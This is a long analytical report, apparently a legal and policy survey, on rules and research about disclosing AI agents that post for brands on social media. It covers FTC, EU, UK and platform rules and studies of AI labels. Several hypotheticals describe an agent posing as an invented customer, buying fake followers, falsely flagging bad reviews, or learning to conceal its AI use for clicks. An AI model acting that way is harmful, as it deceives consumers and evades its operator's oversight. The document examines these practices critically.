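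In New York, by contrast, approving a video counts against the owner, because seeing the invented customer in it helps to establish the owner's actual knowledge. Approval changes little in China, because the labelling measures contain no general exception for text that a person has reviewed. A brand that operates in several of these places would find it simpler to label the account than to argue over whether someone reviewed the drafts carefully enough.

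### The free-speech objection

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A mandatory label makes the operator speak, so American courts would ask the government to justify it.

In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) find three problems with laws that would make all bots identify themselves: the label fits the harm poorly, the laws expose anonymous speakers, and they help censors. They grant that such a label looks harmless at first, since it doesn't ban any message or name the person behind the account.

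The poor fit is clearest with harmless bots. Lamo and Calo imagine one that finds every mention on Twitter of a famous shooting scene in *Star Wars* and replies that Han shot first. It sells nothing and seeks no votes, but a blanket disclosure law meant to prevent fraud and election interference would still burden it. They also worry that the label would spoil some creative uses in which uncertainty about who is speaking is part of the work.

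A label can also fail to address the harm a bot does. Lamo and Calo recount the case of ELLEgirlBuddy, a messaging bot that posed as a teenager to bring girls to a magazine's website. Few of the girls mistook it for a person, so a label would have told most of them what they already knew. But many chatted with it at length, and the company could study the transcripts to learn about its audience. A rule about collecting children's conversations would have addressed that problem more directly.

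The first version of California's bill was broad in the way that Lamo and Calo criticise. It covered any attempt to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity, without distinguishing adverts from jokes or art. The conditions about sales, votes and deceptive content narrowed it, which is why the law now covers so few brand accounts.

### Why adverts are easier to regulate

American courts give commercial speech less protection than political speech, and they are even more tolerant of laws that require factual disclosures in adverts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" terms to add that losing clients might have to pay costs. Under that ruling, a state may require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms on offer, if the requirement is reasonably related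 to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

The statement "An AI agent writes these posts" is certainly factual, but a brand could object that it has nothing to do with the terms on which the bakery sells bread. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices that California required licensed pregnancy clinics to post, partly because the notices concerned services the clinics did not provide. The state would answer that buyers give more weight to a recommendation if they think it comes from someone who can taste the food. That argument is strong for Rosa's breakfast but weak for a post about opening hours, which suggests limiting the duty to accounts that could lead buyers to rely on the speaker being human.

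In Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*, Calo accepts that accounts promoting products for sale differ from those spreading false or controversial information. He considers the part of California's law, SB 1001, that covers voting riskier than the commercial part, since messages meant to influence a vote can be hard to tell from protected political speech. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on SB 1001, recommends widening the commercial part so that the law no longer appears to single out political content.

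### Anonymous human speakers

Enforcing a bot disclosure law could unmask anonymous human speakers. Suppose an anonymous account criticises a mayor every day, and the mayor's supporters report it as an undisclosed bot. The account belongs to a council employee who writes every word herself. The simplest way for her to prove that she is human is to reveal who she is, but she might lose her job if she does. Lamo and Calo argue that a law that never asks for a speaker's name can still force her to reveal it. The demand for proof may be enough to make her stop posting, even if her opponents would not win the case.

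The problem gets worse as agents write better, because readers can no longer be sure from a post's style whether a person wrote it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* adds that bots are technically hard to identify. It also says that labelling laws may suppress the people they are supposed to protect while doing little about malicious accounts, whose operators can leave the label off.

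This objection is serious against a blanket law but weak against a duty on brands. The bakery's account already carries the bakery's name, so an investigator can ask the company for its records without exposing anyone who had reason to hide. The operator of a covert commercial account may want anonymity, but mostly to keep buyers from learning that the praise is advertising.

Europe's rules protect anonymous speakers only in part. Deployers who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way are exempt from their labelling duties, even if they publish the results on social media, but the toolmaker's duties still apply. If a private activist rents an agent to answer politicians, the agent still has to disclose that it is artificial, and under the Commission's guidance it should also disclose on whose behalf it acts. The guidance's passage on agents makes no exception for people who have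 good reason to stay anonymous.

Instead of blanket disclosure, Calo and Lamo suggest holding platforms accountable when they do too little about legitimate concerns over automated speech. The state would then not have to question individual speakers. But a platform under that pressure may ask accounts it suspects are automated for a passport or telephone number, and the council employee would then have to identify herself to a company instead of a court.

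## How does advertising law apply to an agent's posts?

Advertising law is much older than the rules on automation, and it applies to an agent's posts whether or not they carry an AI label. People must be able to recognise an advert as an advert, and it must not mislead them about anything that could affect what they buy.

When the bakery's agent announces on the bakery's page that the rye loaf is back on Saturday, everyone can see who is speaking and why. The agent might instead use the account of Marta, an invented neighbour, to answer someone in a local food group who asks where to find good bread: "I buy their rye every week." Readers will probably trust Marta more than they would trust the bakery, because she seems to have nothing to gain.

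### When a post counts as an endorsement

The main American guidance on such posts is the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides. They explain how the agency interprets Section 5, the ban on deceptive practices. They are not regulations, so the FTC cannot fine a company merely for departing from them, but it may investigate and sue under Section 5.

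An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions or experience of someone other than the advertiser. Marta's reply is therefore an endorsement, even though the bakery's agent wrote it. The endorser is the party whose views the message appears to reflect, which under the Guides "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution".

The FTC added the words "appear to be" to its definition of an endorser in 2023. One commenter found the words ambiguous and suggested "virtual influencers" if the agency meant only those. In the notice accompanying the revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the agency replied that it also meant the writers of fake reviews and "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements". A virtual persona can therefore be an endorser even if it doesn't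 represent a real person.

An invented speaker isn't always an endorser. In one example from the Guides, an announcer whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson praises a painkiller on the company's behalf. This is not an endorsement, because viewers don't take the praise as the announcer's own opinion. A cartoon loaf that reads out a bakery's prices would presumably be a spokesperson too. If the operator gives the persona tastes, a kitchen and a past, its posts are more likely to count as endorsements, because readers have more reason to think it is giving its own view. The Guides' closest example to an AI agent is a dog with a large social media following. If a manufacturer sends the dog's owner a year's worth of dog food coupons and asks for the brand to appear in the dog's feed, the resulting posts are endorsements.

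### Material connections

A material connection is a link between endorser and seller that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. Payment, free products, a job and a family tie can all qualify. The endorser must disclose the connection if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. The FTC's consumer guidance gives the example of a reviewer who says in a video that a resort is the most luxurious place they have ever stayed. Viewers might think differently if they knew the hotel had paid for the praise.

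The Guides also describe an employee of a robot manufacturer who promotes its new product on a discussion board without mentioning the job. The employee should disclose it. A manufacturer's AI agent posting on the same board has an even closer connection to the company, since the company controls the account.

Online, the disclosure must be unavoidable. A note on the profile page is not enough, and neither is one that readers see only after clicking "more". Even a platform's own disclosure tool can be inadequate, for instance if it shows small white text on a pale background for five seconds. An agent that answers hundreds of strangers would therefore need to put the disclosure in each reply. The label "Automated account" wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't identify who benefits from the recommendation.

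### Reposts, old praise and supervision

An agent can create an endorsement by reposting someone else's praise. If an advertiser retweets praise from an unrelated stranger, the FTC treats it as an endorsement for which the advertiser is liable. Suppose a customer posts that a bakery's rye loaf cured her diabetes, and the bakery's agent reposts this because it praises the bakery. The bakery then needs scientific evidence for the claim, and the customer's story does not count as such evidence under the FTC's Endorsement Guides.

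Reposting old posts carries a similar risk. In one of the FTC's examples, a paint manufacturer changes its formula after a contractor has praised the product online. The old post may stay up if its date is clear, but before sharing the post again, the manufacturer must check that the contractor still holds that opinion. An agent that reposts last year's most popular praise won't check unless its operator has told it that the formula changed and that the change makes a check necessary.

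Advertisers should also instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct violations. The FTC rejected commenters' objection that it was unreasonable to expect companies to monitor what endorsers post. That objection is even weaker for an agent, because all its posts pass through software that the operator or its supplier controls.

### The 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials

The FTC's Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials is binding, unlike the Guides, and the agency can seek civil penalties from those who break it. In its notice explaining the rule, the FTC (2024) says that a consumer review appears in a place meant for reviews, such as a shop's product page, while a testimonial is an advertising message that seems to reflect a customer's opinion or experience. Marta's comment in the food group is therefore not a review, but it can be a testimonial because an advertiser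 is behind it.

A business may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents any of these things:

- that the reviewer exists;
- that the reviewer has used the product or otherwise had experience of it;
- what that experience was.

The FTC states that this covers AI-generated reviews. Marta's comment breaks the rule on all three counts.

The FTC added the word "materially" to the final rule after two trade associations complained that the draft would outlaw satirical reviews by people who don't exist. The FTC doubted that many such reviews were at risk, but it accepted that the draft wording might also cover virtual influencers who deceive nobody. The final rule applies "materially" to all three points, so it doesn't prohibit an openly fictional persona unless the persona misleads people about something that matters to their decision.

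Owners, executives and managers who praise their own business must disclose their relationship to it. The exception is a testimonial where the relationship is already clear to the audience. The business also may not spread testimonials from its employees or agents that fail to disclose the relationship, if it should have known about it. "Agents" here means human representatives, because the rule defines a testimonialist as an individual. But if the baker lets her AI agent recommend her bakery's rye bread from her personal account, readers still need to know that she owns the bakery.

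A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule forbids buying followers, likes, views, shares or comments that the buyer knew or should have known were fake, if they materially misrepresent the buyer's importance for a commercial purpose. An agent with a payment card and instructions to "grow the account" might buy 5,000 followers because that is the quickest way to do it. The rule does not cover hidden measures that only a platform's ranking software uses, and the FTC declined a consumer group's request to include them.

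A business may not try to get a review removed by publicly making a false accusation against the reviewer, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Guides add that repeatedly reporting negative reviews as fake without a reasonable basis is unfair or deceptive. An agent told to protect the bakery's rating could do either.

### Knowledge and penalties

A business that creates a fake testimonial itself breaks the rule whether or not it knew the testimonial was false. One that buys reviews or spreads other people's testimonials breaks the rule only if it knew or should have known that they were false. According to the FTC, warning signs include many reviews within a very short time, reviews that arrive too soon after purchase and reviews of the wrong product.

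It is debatable whether a company "creates" what its unsupervised agent writes, but the FTC interprets the word broadly. When a commenter suggested that a business might avoid liability by dictating a fake review for someone else to write down, the agency answered that paying for the transcription would itself be creating the review. An agent that the company set up and prompted seems at least as closely tied to the company as a hired typist.

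A company still faces civil penalties only if it had actual or implied knowledge that its conduct was forbidden, but it can have to compensate consumers even without that knowledge. A baker who never read Marta's posts might therefore avoid a penalty but still have to compensate buyers for their losses.

In letters dated 22 December 2025, the agency put the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, up from $51,744 when it issued the rule. If a court treated sixty fake testimonials as sixty violations, the maximum would be about $3.2 million. But courts decide how to count violations and must weigh statutory factors that can bring the penalty far below the maximum.

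### Enforcement from Devumi to the warning letters

The FTC brought its first case over the sale of fake social media influence in 2019, five years before the rule. Devumi had sold followers, views and likes to actors, athletes, musicians and business people. The FTC counted more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers alone. It argued that Devumi had given its customers the means to deceive others, the theory it later tried against Rytr. Fake followers were a much easier target than a writing tool because they have hardly any honest use. The chief executive, German Calas, agreed to a $2.5 million judgment in a settlement, but the order suspended the rest once he had paid $250,000.

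The FTC adopted the 2024 rule partly because it was hard to get money in such cases. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's most direct way to get refunds. After that, when no specific rule applied, the FTC had to win an administrative case, wait for any appeal, and then prove dishonest or fraudulent conduct in a second case in federal court. Under the 2024 rule, it can seek refunds and penalties in a single lawsuit.

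The December 2025 letters came out on the day the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) tells each company that staff have reason to believe it is breaking the rule but have made no formal finding. The company has five business days to name the person responsible and describe what it will change. The template's sample accusation, which does not depend on AI, describes a business that pays employees for obtaining five-star reviews from friends and relatives and gets reviews from people who have never used its products.

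### The European and British lists of banned practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to show that they affected anyone's decision to buy. The list bans traders from posing as consumers or pretending to act outside their business. Since May 2022 it has also banned them from submitting fake consumer reviews or endorsements, commissioning others to do so, or misrepresenting "social endorsements" such as likes. Marta's comment would break the ban on posing as a consumer even if the bread was good.

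The Directive has a general test for practices outside the list. An advert is misleading if it hides its commercial purpose, the context does not make that purpose clear, and hiding it is likely to affect a consumer's decision. This could apply to an agent that never claims to be a customer but poses as a neutral guide to the town's bakeries while recommending its operator's bread.

Britain kept the ban on posing as a consumer after leaving the EU, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added fake reviews to its list of banned practices. The Act's consumer rules took effect in April 2025. They define a review as fake if it claims to reflect a person's genuine experience but doesn't. They also ban submitting or commissioning a review that conceals an incentive, such as a free loaf. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a company has broken the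 law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission has to ask a court for penalties under its review rule.

### Can an agent say "I love this grinder"?

A maker of coffee grinders might let an agent post on its behalf. The agent has never used a grinder, but its language model will readily write "I love this grinder, I use it every morning", because it learned from text by people who love their grinders.

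The law on claiming to have used a product developed around human endorsers. Under the FTC's Guides, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and anyone an advert presents as a user of the product must really have used it. In one example, a radio presenter talks about enjoying a coffee maker in the morning. Listeners will understand that the presenter uses it regularly, so the advert deceives them if the presenter used it only once, at the manufacturer's demonstration. The FTC also says elsewhere that endorsers shouldn't talk about their experience with a product they haven't tried.

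The FTC alleged that Google gave presenters at the radio company iHeartMedia a script with testimonials for a smartphone and refused to supply the phone when asked. The presenters were real people with recognisable voices, but the experience in the script was not theirs. An agent posting as a satisfied customer adds a second falsehood, because the customer doesn't exist either.

"We love this grinder" is harmless when posted from the manufacturer's own account. Readers understand it as a company praising its goods, so it isn't an endorsement, and it is too vague to count as a factual claim. A persona that openly presents itself as artificial but still describes using the grinder every morning is a harder case.

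In *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, Protzmann (2026) argues that a synthetic performer may not claim to speak from actual experience, and that an "AI-generated" label does not make such a claim true. She is a lawyer at the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry. A NAD vice-president, quoted in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), says that a virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product". The NAD's views are not law, but they fit the FTC's long-standing position that a disclosure cannot correct a false claim.

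Protzmann's argument is strongest for specific claims. "I use it every morning and it has never jammed" is a claim about reliability that buyers may remember after forgetting the label. The argument is weaker for a cartoon coffee bean that says it loves the grinder, because few reasonable consumers would be misled. A company would gain little from testing whether the law allows such a post, since the bean's statement gives buyers no reason to choose the grinder.

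Crowell's *Does the FTC’s Recent Influencer Guidance Address Robots?* raises the question of whether the relevant experience is the AI influencer's or its creators', and finds no answer in the FTC's guidance. The answer probably depends on whom readers take "I" to mean. If the agent drafts posts for the founder's own account and she does use the grinder every morning, the statement can be true, though she should have the chance to reject words that don't reflect her opinion. If the agent posts as an invented home barista, the founder's habits don't support the claim, because readers think they are hearing from an independent customer.

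The agent can still report real people's experiences. It could write that eight of the ten cafés that tried the grinder kept it, provided the company has the records and the cafés were not an unusually favourable sample. It could also have a synthetic presenter speak a real customer's words. The FTC's review rule does not forbid an actor from portraying a real reviewer, and the same reasoning should apply to a generated figure. But the Guides would require the advert to disclose clearly that the person on screen is not the customer, and the figure's appearance must not exaggerate the results. The FTC's examples of such exaggeration include an acne treatment website that pairs accurate testimonials with stock photographs of people with near-perfect skin.

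Smaller details, such as hashtags, can also imply experience. InfoLawGroup's *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers* advises brands to avoid hashtags such as "#girlsworkingout" if they suggest that a virtual persona is human. An agent that copies popular hashtags from other accounts will use these too unless the operator prohibits them.

Claims of expertise raise the same problem, with greater risk to the public. MediaPost reports that in July 2026 The New York Times found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans. The Guides require an endorser presented as an expert to have the relevant qualifications and to have examined the product as thoroughly as such an expert normally would, and an invented doctor meets neither requirement.

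### The Guardian's investigation of invented customers

In June 2026 The Guardian reported that brands were promoting products with AI-generated people who looked like real customers. According to *Brands Secretly Deploy AI Influencers to Mimic Authentic Reviews*, the material included wedding testimonials and videos of people unpacking purchases. It imitated user-generated content, the marketing term for unpolished posts by ordinary customers. The brands had its creators sign non-disclosure agreements to keep the use of AI secret.

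The newspaper's examples were the brands Once, Maket and Ashle, according to AInauten's summary, *Brands using AI-generated influencers to promote products on social media*. Maket described the practice as small-scale testing of marketing "hooks", the openings meant to catch a viewer's attention. Ashle removed several images after the newspaper contacted it. According to a second AInauten summary, an outside detection company judged some of the posts likely to be AI-generated, which is weaker evidence than an admission.

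One creator guessed that AI produced 40 to 60 percent of the content from some big brands, speaking to The Guardian, according to Inshorts' *Brands using AI-generated influencers that mimic real people to promote products*. The summaries describe people making adverts with AI tools, so they don't show that autonomous agents ran any of the accounts. An agent with an image generator could produce the same material without a human creator who might later talk to a journalist.

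A non-disclosure agreement is no defence to a charge of deception, because it does not change what an advert leads viewers to believe. It might even weaken the brand's case, since a company that has paid people to keep quiet about its invented customers will find it hard to argue that it didn't know about them.

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority, the self-regulatory body that applies the industry's advertising code, said its rules did not explicitly require a label on AI-made adverts unless the advert would otherwise mislead. The OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's labelling rules, which were then about to take effect. The contrast is accurate for labels, but British law already forbids traders to pose as consumers. The law firm Wiggin advises advertisers to consider the advert's overall impression,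 and warns that disclosing AI content cannot correct a misleading impression. A synthetic bride's praise for a service she never used would therefore be a problem in Britain with or without a label.

A larger count suggests that brands rarely disclose AI use in their adverts. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports on Resemble AI's study of Facebook and Instagram adverts from 509 brands. About one file in eleven contained AI-generated media, and 70 percent of that media was meant to look real. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed the use of AI. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it has an interest in the result, and detectors make mistakes. The figure also doesn't show how many adverts were unlawful, since an AI-generated kitchen behind a real grinder may not deceive anyone.

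## What happens when automation or sponsorship is disclosed?

If the bakery labels its account "AI agent", readers may trust the account less. They may also click, comment or buy less, or become harder to persuade. Researchers have measured all of these effects, and one can occur without the others. An operator deciding whether to disclose will care mostly about clicks and sales, while a lawmaker worried about manipulation will care more about persuasion.

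### Trust in the account

Disclosing the use of AI usually lowers trust to some extent. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), disclosure lowered trust because people saw the use of AI as less legitimate, whether or not they had already suspected it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that trust fell under both voluntary and compulsory disclosure, so an operator can't expect to avoid the loss by explaining that the law requires the label.

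Disclosing that AI generated an article can lower its perceived accuracy only slightly. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the other readers did, about 4 percent of the scale's range. They were also less interested in learning more about the policy.

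The stated reason for using AI also affects how people react. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when told the images protected someone's privacy than when told they saved money. Even so, people trusted the organisation less when it used generated images than when it used photographs.

### Clicks, comments and sales

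The best-known result on sales predates today's chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a person or a chatbot. Some customers learned at the start that the caller was a machine, while others learned after the conversation, after buying, or not at all. The undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff, but disclosure at the start cut the purchase rate by 79.7 percent. Customers who knew were curt and thought the machine less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

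A later experiment found a much smaller loss. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly varied the automated calls that a Chinese freight platform made to 11,000 truck drivers. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, drivers were about 11 percent less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech improved the results, even when it disclosed what it was. A driver has more reason to listen to an offer of work than a bank customer has to listen to a sales pitch, so the smaller loss doesn't show that people had become used to machines between the two experiments.

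In advertising, the most quoted figure comes from a laboratory experiment and a field test on Google's banner advert network by researchers at New York University and Emory University. Adverts made entirely by AI drew up to 19 percent more clicks than those made by human experts, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. Adverts that disclosed the use of AI had a click rate 31.5 percent lower than unlabelled human adverts, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If both figures have the same baseline, an unlabelled AI advert gets 119 clicks for every 100 that a human one gets, and a labelled AI advert gets about 69, so the label would reduce clicks by about 42 percent.

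Disclosure may reduce clicks on an advert without hurting other measures of its success. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers* reports that the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video adverts with 900 Americans. None of the labels significantly reduced viewers' memory of the advert, liking for it, attitudes to the brand or choice of that brand.

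Disclosure can increase interest in a product while reducing purchases. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues report a field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-selling site, where the average car cost about $62,000. When a summary of a car's reviews listed both strengths and weaknesses, labeling it "AI-Generated" raised the share of users who asked for a dealer consultation from 2.51 to 2.97 percent, but halved the share who bought, from 0.10 to 0.05 percent. The purchase result is based on small numbers, with 70 buyers without the label and 38 with it. The researchers suggest that people assumed the AI had read a great many reviews, so they found both the praise and the criticism more credible. When the summary contained only praise, the label slightly reduced consultations and left the purchase rate almost unchanged.

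### The labelled agent on Weibo

The closest evidence on social media agents comes from Weibo, a Chinese platform that had 260 million daily users in 2024. That year it offered leading influencers an agent that answers comments from the influencer's own account, with an "AI Agent" tag beside the name. The influencer switches the agent on but does not write or approve its replies. *When Influencers Delegate Replies*, a paper by Yang Gao and three colleagues in Information Systems Research, covers 225 influencers who activated the agent in summer 2024. It compares how behaviour changed among commenters who received an AI reply with how it changed among those who received none.

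People who got an AI reply commented on about 0.1 more of the influencer's posts per day, compared with an average of 0.29, for around two weeks. The effect was larger among loyal followers and smaller for influencers who did a lot of commercial work. Replies worked better when they were relevant, prompt, rare and in the influencer's style. The agent answered only about 5 percent of comments. Gao told Levitt (2026), in *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?*, that answering everyone would make the influencer look "too desperate". An AI reply had no significant effect if the influencer had already personally replied to someone under the post.

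The followers probably knew that AI wrote the replies. In a separate survey, 300 people saw a tagged reply, and 83 percent thought that AI had written it with little or no help from the influencer. The study compared labelled replies with no reply, so it shows that an operator who would otherwise leave a comment unanswered can gain from an openly automated reply. It does not show whether the tag reduces that gain, because nobody received the same reply without the tag. Novelty may also have helped, because on posts from November and December 2024 the estimated gain was only 0.01 to 0.03 posts per day.

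These followers had chosen to follow a real person whose account the agent served. Marta, the neighbour the bakery invented, has no such relationship with people, and a tag would remove their only reason to trust her.

### Persuasion

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. They measured each person's support for the policy before and after. On average, the message raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11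 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Britain. Their label made the article seem less accurate but did not change readers' support for universal basic income.

Stronger warnings don't necessarily help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A permanent banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything measured, perhaps because many participants had already realised this. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced trust, but participants who saw it remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no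 more willing to apologise or make amends.

By contrast, in an earlier experiment described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. The findings may differ partly because of what researchers measured, since a reader can call an argument weak and still shift towards its conclusion. The result of Gallegos and colleagues also has limits. Calling the author an "expert" model may have made it seem more credible, and the messages relied on evidence rather than personal stories. An agent that persuades people with a story about growing up in its father's bakery might lose much more influence when they learn that it is an AI.

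### Do unlabelled posts start to look human?

One objection to labels is that they may mislead people about unlabelled posts and accounts. If honest operators label their agents, readers may assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person, which helps operators who leave the label off.

There is good evidence that people use labels on AI-generated pictures as a guide to whether the accompanying claims are true, although the labels only indicate how the pictures were made. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts, some with AI-generated pictures and some with human-made ones. Labelling the AI pictures made people less likely to believe the claims that came with them, whether those claims were false or true. It also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made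 pictures.

People do not simply assume that a human wrote unlabelled text. When Gallegos and colleagues showed readers a message without a label, 39 percent thought a person had written it, 31 percent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. But each reader saw only one message, so the experiment could not show what happens once labels are common. The image study comes closer to that situation and supports the objection, so labelling only some posts can leave readers worse off when they read the rest.

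### Do people stop noticing labels?

The other objection is that if every second post carries a label, people will stop noticing labels, as they do cookie notices. The experiments can't settle this because they test labels when they are most noticeable, with participants who see one or a few items and know they will be asked about them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a label can affect how people process a face as soon as they see it, but looking at faces in a laboratory is different from scrolling through a feed several times a day.

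There are signs that people may come to care less about labels even if they still see them. Wang and colleagues first told half of their participants what generative AI is and that publishers increasingly use it. For that half, the label reduced the article's perceived accuracy less. In the 2019 sales calls, disclosure also hurt sales less among customers who had experience of AI. If this continues, honest operators will lose less by labeling their content, but the labels will also influence readers less.

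A label that readers overlook can still help regulators and researchers, who can search for it. The largest study of hidden sponsorship on Twitter depended on being able to search for such labels.

### Undisclosed sponsorship on Twitter

Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, collected over 100 million posts that mentioned any of 268 brands between 2014 and 2021. Only 773,393 of them carried a disclosure such as "#ad". To estimate how many of the others were also paid for, the researchers trained a program to distinguish adverts from ordinary conversation by their language. They used the disclosed posts as examples of adverts. For examples of ordinary conversation, they chose posts that contained common conversational phrases, such as "last night", and none of the phrases most typical of adverts.

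The program made mistakes, so the researchers corrected for them. It classified 76 percent of the remaining posts as ordinary. On test posts, it had recognised 91.8 percent of the ordinary ones, but had also mistaken 10.8 percent of the sponsored ones for ordinary. If *p* is the true share of ordinary posts, then:

0.760 = 0.918*p* + 0.108(1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of about 0.80, so roughly a fifth of the posts were probably hidden adverts. The researchers estimated that 96 percent of all sponsored posts, almost 19 million, were undisclosed.

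The estimate assumes that hidden adverts use the same language as disclosed ones, so it could mistakenly count a fan who writes like a copywriter as sponsored. When the researchers deliberately biased the method against finding hidden adverts, the undisclosed share was still 82 percent. Readers can't reliably recognize hidden adverts themselves. In a survey of Twitter users who saw sponsored posts with the disclosure removed, 34 percent failed to identify them as sponsored.

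Over the same years, the FTC issued clearer guidance, sent letters to 90 influencers and marketers, and brought several cases. Yet the average brand still left 94.4 percent of its sponsored posts undisclosed in 2021, down from 98.4 percent in 2014. In 2019 the agency called for disclosures at the beginning of posts, but only nine of the 268 brands clearly moved theirs. Those nine also began to disclose more of their adverts.

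Ershov and colleagues point out that enforcement remained weak even as the rules became stricter. The FTC had fined no influencers, and of the brands it caught, only the tea company Teami had paid a fine, of $1 million, about the price of four celebrity posts. Ershov's earlier research on German Instagram influencers, who faced strict rules, put the undisclosed share at 40 to 60 percent. The methods and platforms differ, but the lower figure suggests that strict rules can change behaviour more than the American record implies.

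### The incentive to conceal

An operator can profit when people mistake AI work for human work, even without lying outright. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, studied 4,633 online adverts from campaigns that used both AI-generated and human-made pictures without disclosing which were which. Separate raters judged how artificial each picture looked. AI pictures that did not look artificial to them had an average click rate of 0.79 percent, compared with 0.62 percent for AI pictures that did and 0.67 percent for human-made pictures that looked human. An agent that keeps whatever gets the most clicks could therefore learn to hide its use of AI even if its operator never asked it to.

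The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the trade body for online advertising, uses the loss of clicks to argue against labelling every advert. According to MediaPost, its guidelines cite the 31.5 percent figure and recommend disclosure only where AI poses a material risk of misleading people. That is reasonable for an advert that shows a real coffee grinder in an AI-generated kitchen. But the figure also weakens the industry's argument, because it suggests that many consumers consider the use of AI material in itself. We can't tell from the figure alone whether viewers felt misled or merely dislike AI.

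A voluntary disclosure norm puts those who follow it at a disadvantage. Suppose two grinder makers run similar AI adverts and only one labels them. Based on the figures from New York University and Emory, the honest company gets about 69 clicks for every 119 its rival gets. If readers also come to assume that unlabelled adverts are made by humans, the rival's advantage may grow. The operators most likely to disclose voluntarily are those with little to lose, such as an influencer whose fans are happy to get any answer. A company that posts as an invented customer has the most to lose, and its readers most need the label. Resemble AI's finding that brands almost never disclose AI use in their adverts fits these incentives.

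A compulsory label removes the rival's advantage only if the penalty and the chance of getting caught are high enough to make concealment unprofitable. Weibo avoided this problem for its own agent by attaching the tag itself, so influencers could not use the agent and hide it. That works for software the platform supplies, but an agent that logs in through the website like any other user, as Kyle Law did on LinkedIn, gets no tag unless the platform detects it or its operator discloses it.

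## What do the platforms allow?

Platform rules are terms of a contract, so an operator who breaks them usually risks losing the account rather than paying a fine. But a platform can act within hours, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived. Its rules also cover conduct that disclosure and advertising laws mostly don't, such as replying to strangers.

Most large platforms let software publish posts. They are much stricter about software that contacts people who haven't asked to hear from it, and they disagree about how far labeling activity as automated makes it acceptable.

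### X's rules on labels and replies

X's *Developer Guidelines* apply to accounts that post through its API, the interface it provides for other software. Operators must switch on an "Automated" label, state in the account's biography that it is a bot and who runs it ("Bot by @yourcompany" is enough), and link to an account that a person manages. X's *Developer Policy* adds that operators should "never mislead or confuse people" about whether an account is a bot. X therefore already requires by contract roughly what the European Commission wants agents to disclose, namely that they are machines and who is behind them. The bakery could comply in a few minutes, but not with Marta, its invented neighbour, because X bans bots that impersonate humans.

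A labelled agent may post for information, entertainment or novelty. It may not repeat nearly identical posts or post automatically about trending topics. An agent that seeks engagement might well learn to do both.

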